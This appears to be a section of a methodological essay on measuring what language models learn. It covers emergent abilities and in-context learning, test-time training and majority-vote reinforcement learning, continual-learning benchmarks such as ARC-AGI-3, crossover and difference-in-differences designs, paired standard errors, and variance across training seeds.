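### Emergent abilities and in-context learning

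*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) defines an ability as emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones don't, so nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller models. Evaluators often tested for such abilities with solved examples in the prompt. Lu, Bigoulaeva and colleagues (2024) asked in their title whether emergent abilities are "just in-context learning".

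Lu and colleagues report about 1,000 experiments, according to Bonial and colleagues, one of whom also worked on the Lu paper. Base models could not solve the benchmark tasks without examples in the prompt, while instruction-tuned models could solve a range of them. The tasks that instruction-tuned models solved without examples overlapped heavily with those that base models solved with examples. Lu and colleagues suggest that instruction tuning lets a written instruction trigger the same process that examples trigger in a base model. On this view, abilities seem to emerge because in-context learning gets stronger as models grow, until it is strong enough for a particular task.

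The overlap does not establish a shared mechanism. Pretraining may have given both kinds of model the same knowledge, which examples and instruction tuning elicit in different ways. Without examples, the base models may also have failed some tasks because they did not answer in the expected form.

In a follow-up study, *The Inherent Limits of Pretrained LLMs*, three of the same researchers (Bigoulaeva, Tayyar Madabushi and Gurevych, 2025) instruction-tuned 90 models, starting from versions of Llama 2 and Mistral with up to 13 billion parameters. They compared instruction-tuned models with base models given correct examples in the prompt. Their control was the base model without examples, which scored near chance on tasks from BIG-bench, a large collection of language model tests.

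Scores in the two main conditions were significantly correlated across tasks. This is weak evidence for a common mechanism, since almost any two language models will do better on the easier tasks. Both kinds of model also did badly when the researchers translated the prompts into Scottish Gaelic, which is weak evidence for a similar reason. The instruction-tuned models solved none of the BIG-bench tasks that the base models failed with examples. This is stronger evidence, but there were only six such tasks, and the models may have seen some of the test material in pretraining. The instruction tuning also consisted of written examples, so the result doesn't settle whether reinforcement learning can add new abilities.

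A model can work out a task from its context only if pretraining made that possible. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci, 2025) describes a study that traced how models continue abstract patterns such as ABA. Early layers replace the words with variables, middle layers continue the pattern in those variables, and later layers turn the result back into a word. The study found this process in three model families with 2 to 72 billion parameters. Four versions of the older and smaller GPT-2 lacked a robust form of the first step and did poorly on the task. In-context learning may therefore explain when a model solves such a task, but larger models seem to have acquired better mechanisms for it during training.

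### Updating the weights on the test

Most evaluators freeze a model's weights during a test. In test-time training, a program updates them on material from the test before the model answers. *ARC Prize 2024* (2024) describes this as a dominant approach among language models entered in a competition on ARC-AGI-1, a set of puzzles unrelated to the school science questions called ARC. Each puzzle typically shows three to five pairs of coloured grids, and the solver must find the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. The pairs serve as a tiny training set. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Test-Time Training for Few-Shot Learning* (2024) traces updating a model on data related to a single test item back to 1992.

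The gains over a frozen model can be large. *Don't throw the baby out with the bathwater* (2025) reports results on ARC puzzles that the model's developers had never seen. The model solved several altered versions of each puzzle, and a program then reversed the alterations and took a vote among the answers. This raised accuracy to 2.6 times the pretrained model's. Test-time fine-tuning brought a further threefold increase. Voting doesn't change any weights, so the right control for the fine-tuning is a frozen model that also votes. Comparing the final system with a frozen model's single answer would attribute both gains to the weight updates.

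Comparison with a frozen model shows how much the updates add, but not how much the result depends on earlier training. An evaluator can test that dependence by applying the same updates to a less trained model. Deliège and Van Droogenbroeck (2026), in *Pretraining and Test-Time Training Budgets Matter for ARC*, did this with VARC and TRM, two small networks built for these puzzles. Some copies started from random weights and others had been pretrained on 400 training puzzles. The researchers restored the starting weights after every test puzzle, so nothing could carry over to the next. The table shows the best score in each condition, with two guesses allowed per grid.

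| Network | Updates from random weights | Updates after pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| VARC, 18 million parameters | 35.5% | 40.0% |
| TRM, 7 million parameters | 19.6% | 37.5% |

Without pretraining, VARC reached nearly 90% of its best score, while TRM reached only about half of its best. Someone who saw only the pretrained scores might conclude that pretraining taught both networks about the same amount.

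The comparison somewhat favours pretraining, because each pretrained score is the best of 16 settings, while each score without pretraining is the best of four. Each setting also had only one run. The study did not test frozen networks, so we don't know how many puzzles the pretrained copies would have solved without updates. Showing each network about 20 times as much material during the test raised its score in every comparison, by 8 to 19 points for the copies without pretraining. A trained model and its less trained control therefore need the same amount of updating during the test. For a fine-tuned language model, that control would be its base model.

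#### Rewards without an answer key

Most tests don't supply solved pairs. *TTRL* (2025) describes test-time reinforcement learning, which trains a model on test questions without their answers. The model answers each question many times, and a program rewards every answer that matches the most common one. Shao and colleagues used nearly the same reward on training questions when they compared true and spurious rewards.

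Such training can raise accuracy even though it adds no information from outside. Suppose that on half of the questions, the model's most common answer is right, and it gives that answer on 40% of tries. On the other half, it gives a particular wrong answer on 40% of tries and the right one on 30%. Its average accuracy on a single try is 35%. If training makes it always give its most common answer, it gets all of the first half right and all of the second half wrong, and so scores 50%. But the frozen model would also have scored 50% if the evaluator had taken a majority vote over its answers. The 15-point gain shows only that training made the model more consistent.

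*TTRL* reports that trained models can score higher than the majority vote that supplied their rewards, and that they nearly match models trained on the test questions with the correct answers. The first result suggests that updates on some questions help with others. An evaluator could check this by training on half of the test questions and scoring the model on the other half. Training with random rewards would be a useful second control, since random rewards alone can improve some models.

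In the second half of the questions in this example, training makes the model worse. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes how a popular wrong answer earns rewards and gains a larger share of the votes in each round, and uses an outside tool to check answers before rewarding them. In *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) separate two sources of error. The most common answer in a small sample may, by chance, differ from the model's most likely answer, which more samples would fix. The model's most likely answer may also be wrong, which they argue generally can't be detected without outside supervision. Growing agreement among a model's answers is therefore not evidence that it is learning the subject.

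### Adaptation as the ability to be measured

Resetting a model before every question makes sense if the claim is about what it learned before the test. But a company that plans to use an agent for months may care more about how quickly the agent learns its systems, and resetting the agent would hide this.

*Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) tests this ability with six tasks, each containing a hidden structure that a system can discover only through experience. In one task, an agent answers 40 questions about a database with obscure table names. It can make up to 15 exploratory queries per question, and it scores higher if it uses fewer. An agent that remembers how the tables are organised needs fewer queries later. Halfway through, the tables get new names, so some of what the agent has learned becomes wrong.

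For each question, the gain is the system's score with its accumulated memory minus its score without that memory. The benchmark divides the average gain by the largest gain possible to get the normalised gain. This is the same formula used to rescale scores for guessing, with the memory-free score in place of chance. In the example with 50 requests, the normalised gain is (72.4 − 25)/(100 − 25), or 63%. Since both scores come from the same system and questions, prior knowledge or question difficulty alone can't produce a gain.

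The best system, Claude Sonnet 4.6 with the whole history in its context, had a normalised gain of 25.4%, compared with 18.2% for the same model with only a notepad. On a second scale, which compares every system with the same memory-free model, the two versions scored 22.3% and 3.5%. The notepad version looks much weaker on this scale because it started from a lower score without memory. A system can also show a gain because its memory-free version fails. In the database task, the score without memory often fell to zero, and memory mainly prevented this. Evaluators should therefore report the scores with and without memory as well as the gain.

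*Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) points out that many benchmarks supply a finished history and then ask questions about it. This tests whether a system can use past information, but usually can't show that it formed a new capability during the evaluation. The evidence for learning is stronger when feedback improves the system's later behaviour compared with a matched control.

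An agent can also learn within a single task, and resetting it between tasks doesn't prevent this. In *Learn Now, Use Next, Trust Later* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026), agents with frozen weights turned the result of each step into guidance for the next. In most settings, they already had an advantage on their first attempt at a task. Even an agent's first score may therefore include learning from the test.

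Chollet (2026) introduced ARC-AGI-3, which is designed to test such learning with unfamiliar games that come without instructions. A player has to work out both the rules and the goal by making moves. Human testers could solve all the games, while the leading AI systems scored below 1% in March 2026. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that, later that year, the model scored 62.7% when it could carry forward only the notes it chose to write, and 99.9% when OpenAI's own system also preserved its hidden reasoning between requests. With reasoning effort set to "low" for both forms of memory, the scores were 17.5% and 98.0%. The model's weights were the same, so this difference of about 80 points came from how the system managed its memory.

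ARC Prize also counts actions to measure how much experience a player needed. With its reasoning preserved, Astra used fewer actions than the median successful human on 96% of the levels. Bonial and colleagues argue that in-context learning keeps a language model close to the examples a user supplies. Astra had no solved examples in these games, but it saw the results of its moves, and their claim excludes agents that get such feedback.

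Turning memory off would be a poor control for ARC-AGI-3, because a player that forgets every move can hardly learn a game's rules. To test whether a particular stage of training made a model better at adapting, an evaluator would have to compare the model from before that stage with the model from after it, using the same games and the same form of memory.

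## Combining several baselines in one experiment

Each baseline has a weakness that another can cover. A chance baseline does not account for habits the model had before training, and an untrained control may have habits that training removes. Hamrick and Sachs therefore recommend triangulation (using several baselines together) and better statistics.

Redington and Chater propose that a trained group should score reliably above both chance and the untrained group. This rule would reject the apparent learning in Test A from the grammar experiments, where losing a dislike of doubled letters raised the score from 40% to 50%. But it isn't strict enough, because Reber and Perruchet's students who memorised random strings would pass it. It can also miss real learning if training replaces a bias that happened to favour the right answers.

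### Two copies as each other's control

A crossover design needs two sets of training material, A and B, that follow different rules. The evaluator fine-tunes one copy of a model on A and another on B, then gives both the same test. Suppose A and B are invented languages with the same words but different word orders. For each question, a copy sees one new sentence from each language and must choose which is well formed. It scores a point for choosing the sentence from the language it was trained on.

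Suppose also that the model picked the A sentence 60% of the time before training, perhaps because A's word order resembles English. If neither copy learns anything, both still pick A 60% of the time. The copy trained on A scores 60%, the copy trained on B scores 40%, and the average is 50%. In general, if the two copies pick A sentences at rates *a* and *b*, the average score is

(*a* + 1 − *b*)/2 = 50% + (*a* − *b*)/2,

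so it exceeds 50% only if the copy trained on A picks A sentences more often than the other copy does.

| What training does | Copy trained on A | Copy trained on B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60% | 40% | 50% |
| Removes the preference for A from both copies | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Adds 10 points of knowledge to each copy | 70% | 50% | 60% |
| Removes the preference only from the copy trained on B | 60% | 50% | 55% |

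In the second row, the copy trained on B rises from 40% to 50% without learning any of the language. A comparison with the untrained model would count this rise as learning because it relies on the additivity assumption. The crossover average stays at 50% because it requires only that training change the old preference equally in both copies.

In the last row, training changes the preference in only one copy. For example, if B sentences are longer, training on B might remove the model's preference for short sentences. The average would then exceed 50% even though neither copy has learned any word order. Redington and Chater therefore recommend using two grammars with similar properties, such as string length and letters.

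They would also include an untrained group. When testing a model, this is the starting model, which the evaluator already has. Suppose the copy trained on A scores 80% and the copy trained on B scores 40%. If the starting model picks A 60% of the time, only the first copy has improved. If it picks A 70% of the time, each copy has improved by ten points. Dividing the gain between the copies depends on the additivity assumption, but their average score is 60% in both cases.

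Dienes and Altmann used a crossover without an untrained group. Their participants learned a grammar from one kind of sequence, such as colour names, then judged sequences of another kind, such as coloured patches, and scored above 60%. Redington and Chater pointed out that the two grammars might have been easy to tell apart without training. This is a weak objection to the claim that people learned something, because a shared preference for one grammar can't explain the result if both groups count equally in the score. It matters more for how much they learned, because if sequences from the two grammars look obviously different, remembering one detail may be enough to sort nearly all of them.

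A crossover measures only what distinguishes A from B, so anything both sets teach, such as the answer format, cancels out. Some claims also have no natural opposite. Perruchet warned Redington and Chater that it may be impossible to write two opposing grammars that differ only in which letters they allow in particular positions. An evaluator could invent a false pharmacology to set against the real one, but the two would not be equally easy to learn for a base model that already knows some of the real one.

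### Comparing two changes

Without opposing material, an evaluator can compare how much a model improves on material it trained on with how much it improves on similar material it didn't. This method is difference-in-differences:

effect = (*T*_after − *T*_before) − (*U*_after − *U*_before),

where *T* is the score on the trained material and *U* the score on the untrained material.

Lesci and colleagues used difference-in-differences to measure memorisation of passages in pretraining. This method subtracts any difference in how easy the trained and held-out passages were to predict before training. Comparing the two sets only after training would assume that they started out equally easy to predict, which may be false if, for instance, developers removed duplicates from the training text but not from the held-out text.

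The comparison assumes parallel trends, meaning that without the training, the average scores on both sets would have changed by the same amount. It also assumes that training on a passage has no effect before it happens. An earlier copy of the passage in the training data could violate this second assumption, and Lesci and colleagues used models trained on deduplicated text.

One study followed about 14,300 trained and 2,000 held-out passages through the first pass over the data, using Pythia models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters. At every stage of the pass, the models showed memorisation immediately after training on passages, but much of it was no longer detectable by the end. What remained was strongest for the passages seen last, and in the smallest model the effect did not persist. The measured effect of training can therefore depend on how long after training the evaluator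 runs the test.

An evaluator can check whether the two sets improved at the same rate before the training. Parallel trends are doubtful if they didn't, or if one set starts near 100%, since its score has little room to rise.

The material left out of training has to suit the claim being tested. Lesci and colleagues wanted to remove general improvement in prediction, so passages from the same source were the right comparison. Held-out pharmacology questions would not work for testing whether fine-tuning taught a model pharmacology. A model that had learned the subject would improve on those questions too, and subtracting that improvement would remove the effect being measured. The evaluator needs questions from another subject, but practice with the answer format may not raise scores equally in both subjects.

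A crossover can correct for this. In the pharmacology example, suppose the developer tests all three models on both subjects, with these results:

| Model | Pharmacology test | History test |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 45% | 40% |
| Copy trained on pharmacology | 60% | 49% |
| Copy trained on history | 57% | 52% |

The pharmacology copy gained 15 points in its own subject and 9 in history, so difference-in-differences gives 6 points. The history copy gained 12 points in each, which gives zero. The estimates differ because the trends are not parallel. Training on the other subject raised the pharmacology score by 12 points but the history score by only 9. This 3-point difference raises the first estimate by 3 points and lowers the second by 3, so their average, 3 points, is the better estimate of what studying a subject added.

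Human judgements of difficulty are a poor way to match two sets of questions. *New Report* (2026), from the US standards agency NIST, describes an analysis of 22 leading models on hard science questions. The question writers' difficulty labels were only weakly related to how difficult the questions were for the models. If both sets come from one pool, assigning questions at random is safer. Otherwise, the evaluator can match questions by other models' scores.

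### Which features drive the answers

Total scores don't show why a model's answers changed. Item-level regression predicts each answer from features of the test item. For yes/no questions about letter strings, the equation might be

log(*p*/(1 − *p*)) = *a* + *rR* + *dD* + *T*(*a*′ + *r*′*R* + *d*′*D*),

where *p* is the probability of a "yes". *R* is 1 if the string follows the target rule, *D* is 1 if it contains a doubled letter, and *T* is 1 for the trained model; otherwise each is 0. The weights *r* and *d* measure how strongly the rule and the doubled letters influence the untrained model, and *r*′ and *d*′ measure how training changed those influences. If the model learned the rule, *r*′ should be positive. If training only removed a dislike of doubled letters, *d* should be negative, *d*′ positive and *r*′ close to zero.

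In Test A, regression would show that training had only removed the dislike of doubled letters. Regression can show this because only some of the grammatical strings had doubled letters. If all of them had doubled letters and none of the ungrammatical strings did, no analysis could separate the effect of doubled letters from that of grammaticality.

Perruchet and Reber objected that regression works only for features the experimenter has thought of, and this is as true for models as for people. Suppose the right options in a dataset tend to be the longest, and fine-tuning teaches a model to pick long options. If the regression has no term for length, *r*′ will be positive even if the model has learned nothing about the rule. A partial-input baseline may show that the options contain some clue before anyone has identified it. Regression is therefore more useful for explaining a difference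 between models than for proving that the difference comes from learning the rule.

### Questions and prompts

A result from one set of questions may not hold for others. NIST distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is accuracy on the questions in the test, from generalised accuracy, which is accuracy across all similar questions. Two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalised accuracy. Redington and Chater similarly pointed out that when all participants in a grammar experiment see the same strings, the results strictly apply only to those strings. They recommend drawing new training and test strings for each participant where possible, and an evaluator can do the same for each training run.

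Related questions provide less evidence than the same number of independent ones. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, examined DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages. The standard error of a model's score was 0.44 points when he treated the questions as independent and 1.34 when he grouped them by passage.

For the same reason, *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) resamples whole questions to estimate error, keeping all the paraphrases of a question together. It also runs a null test that compares two samples of answers from the same model. If the procedure regularly detects a difference between these samples, the evaluator can't trust the differences it detects between models.

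Scores also vary with the wording of the prompt and, if a language model grades the answers, with the choice of grading model. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, found that standard errors that ignored such choices were 53% to 70% too small in two applications. Adding more questions makes the problem worse, because it narrows the reported interval without reducing the variation from prompts and grading models. Evaluators should average over several prompts or, if they report only the best prompt's score, compare it with the maximum random baseline.

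### The error of a difference

When two models answer the same questions, they tend to find the same ones hard. An evaluator can use this to measure the difference between them more precisely. Miller gives the paired standard error as

SE(A − B) = √(SE_A² + SE_B² − 2*r* · SE_A · SE_B),

where *r* is the correlation between the two models' scores on individual questions.

In the pharmacology example, one copy scored 60% on 400 questions and the history copy scored 57%, with standard errors of 2.4 and 2.5 points. Without pairing, the standard error of the difference is 3.5 points. If the correlation between the two copies' scores on each question is 0.7, pairing reduces it to 1.9 points, and the 95% interval for the three-point difference runs from about −0.7 to 6.7. The developer therefore can't yet conclude that the pharmacology in the training data contributed to the score. With the same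 scores and correlation, the difference would be significant with about 620 questions.

Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that, with one answer per question, the paired standard error of the difference is usually close to the standard error of one model's score. Two copies of the same base model may agree more than most pairs, as in this example.

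Sampling several answers to each question reduces the error further. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, Wang calculates that two typical models scoring about 50% must differ by 11 points for the difference to be significant in an unpaired comparison. Pairing lowers this to 8 points, and pairing with averaged answers lowers it to between 2 and 4. But averaging can't remove the variation from the choice of questions. In one of Miller's examples, where difficulty is spread evenly, two answers per question reduce the variance of a model's score by a third and four reduce it by half, but no number reduces it by more than two thirds.

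Wang used 500 software tasks to compare two training runs that started from the same checkpoint. In a paired comparison with one answer per task, the difference was 1.7 standard errors. When he averaged the scores over five consecutive checkpoints, the difference was 3.5 standard errors. This is strong evidence that one run produced better models than the other, but it doesn't show that the better run's training method would produce better models again.

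### Training seeds

A training seed is the number that fixes the random choices in a training run, such as the starting values of new weights and the order of the examples. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026) tested how much seeds matter. They replaced the final attention layer and output table of Qwen2.5-0.5B with random values, then continued training on a mixture of 10% MMLU questions and 90% news text. They did this with each of 80 seeds, and the resulting models fell into two clusters. Models in one cluster scored near 0% on MMLU because they failed to answer in the multiple-choice format, while those in the other scored 25% or more.

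The split also appeared in a second experiment. Zhao and colleagues trained small networks from scratch to turn statements into questions, with examples that fitted two different grammatical rules. On test sentences that distinguished the rules, most of the six-layer networks scored 100%, but some scored 0% because they had learned the other rule.

The MMLU experiment probably exaggerates the risk for ordinary fine-tuning, which starts with all the pretrained weights intact. The larger Qwen2.5-1.5B scored around or above chance with every seed. But the clusters in the smaller model remained when the researchers measured the probability of the right answers instead of accuracy, so they were not just an effect of the scoring. Mao and colleagues' runs with random rewards also varied widely, even though they started from intact weights.

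The timing of a test can add to this variation. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) studied Pythia models with up to 410 million parameters, using ten random initialisations for each size. Some abilities appeared suddenly at points in training that varied randomly between runs, so two runs that would both acquire an ability can look very different if they are tested after only one has acquired it.

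Suppose half of all runs fail and score 0%, and half succeed and score 30%, whatever the training data. If a developer trains one model on the real data and one on the control data, there is a one in four chance that only the first succeeds, and the real data will then appear to add 30 points. Testing the two models on more questions would not reveal the mistake. With five runs on each dataset, the standard error of the difference between the averages is still 9.5 points, and with 20 it is 4.7. When scores cluster like this, the developer should report the share of successful runs and their average score separately.

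Showing that a training method or ingredient works requires repeated training runs, and error bars computed from the test questions can't replace them. Wang compared pairs of runs that differed only in their seeds. On Natural Questions, a factual test, significant differences between the runs were more common than those error bars predict, and on HellaSwag they were less common. Choosing between two finished models doesn't require more training runs.

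| Claim | Baselines | What else to include |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining taught it | Chance; the same network with random weights | Several prompts; repeated pretraining runs if the claim is about the method |
| Fine-tuning taught it | Chance; the starting model with its best prompt | Paired errors; the change on another subject, to allow for practice with the format |
| This ingredient taught it | Chance; the starting model; a copy trained on matched data without the ingredient, or a crossover | Several runs on each dataset; regression on item features |
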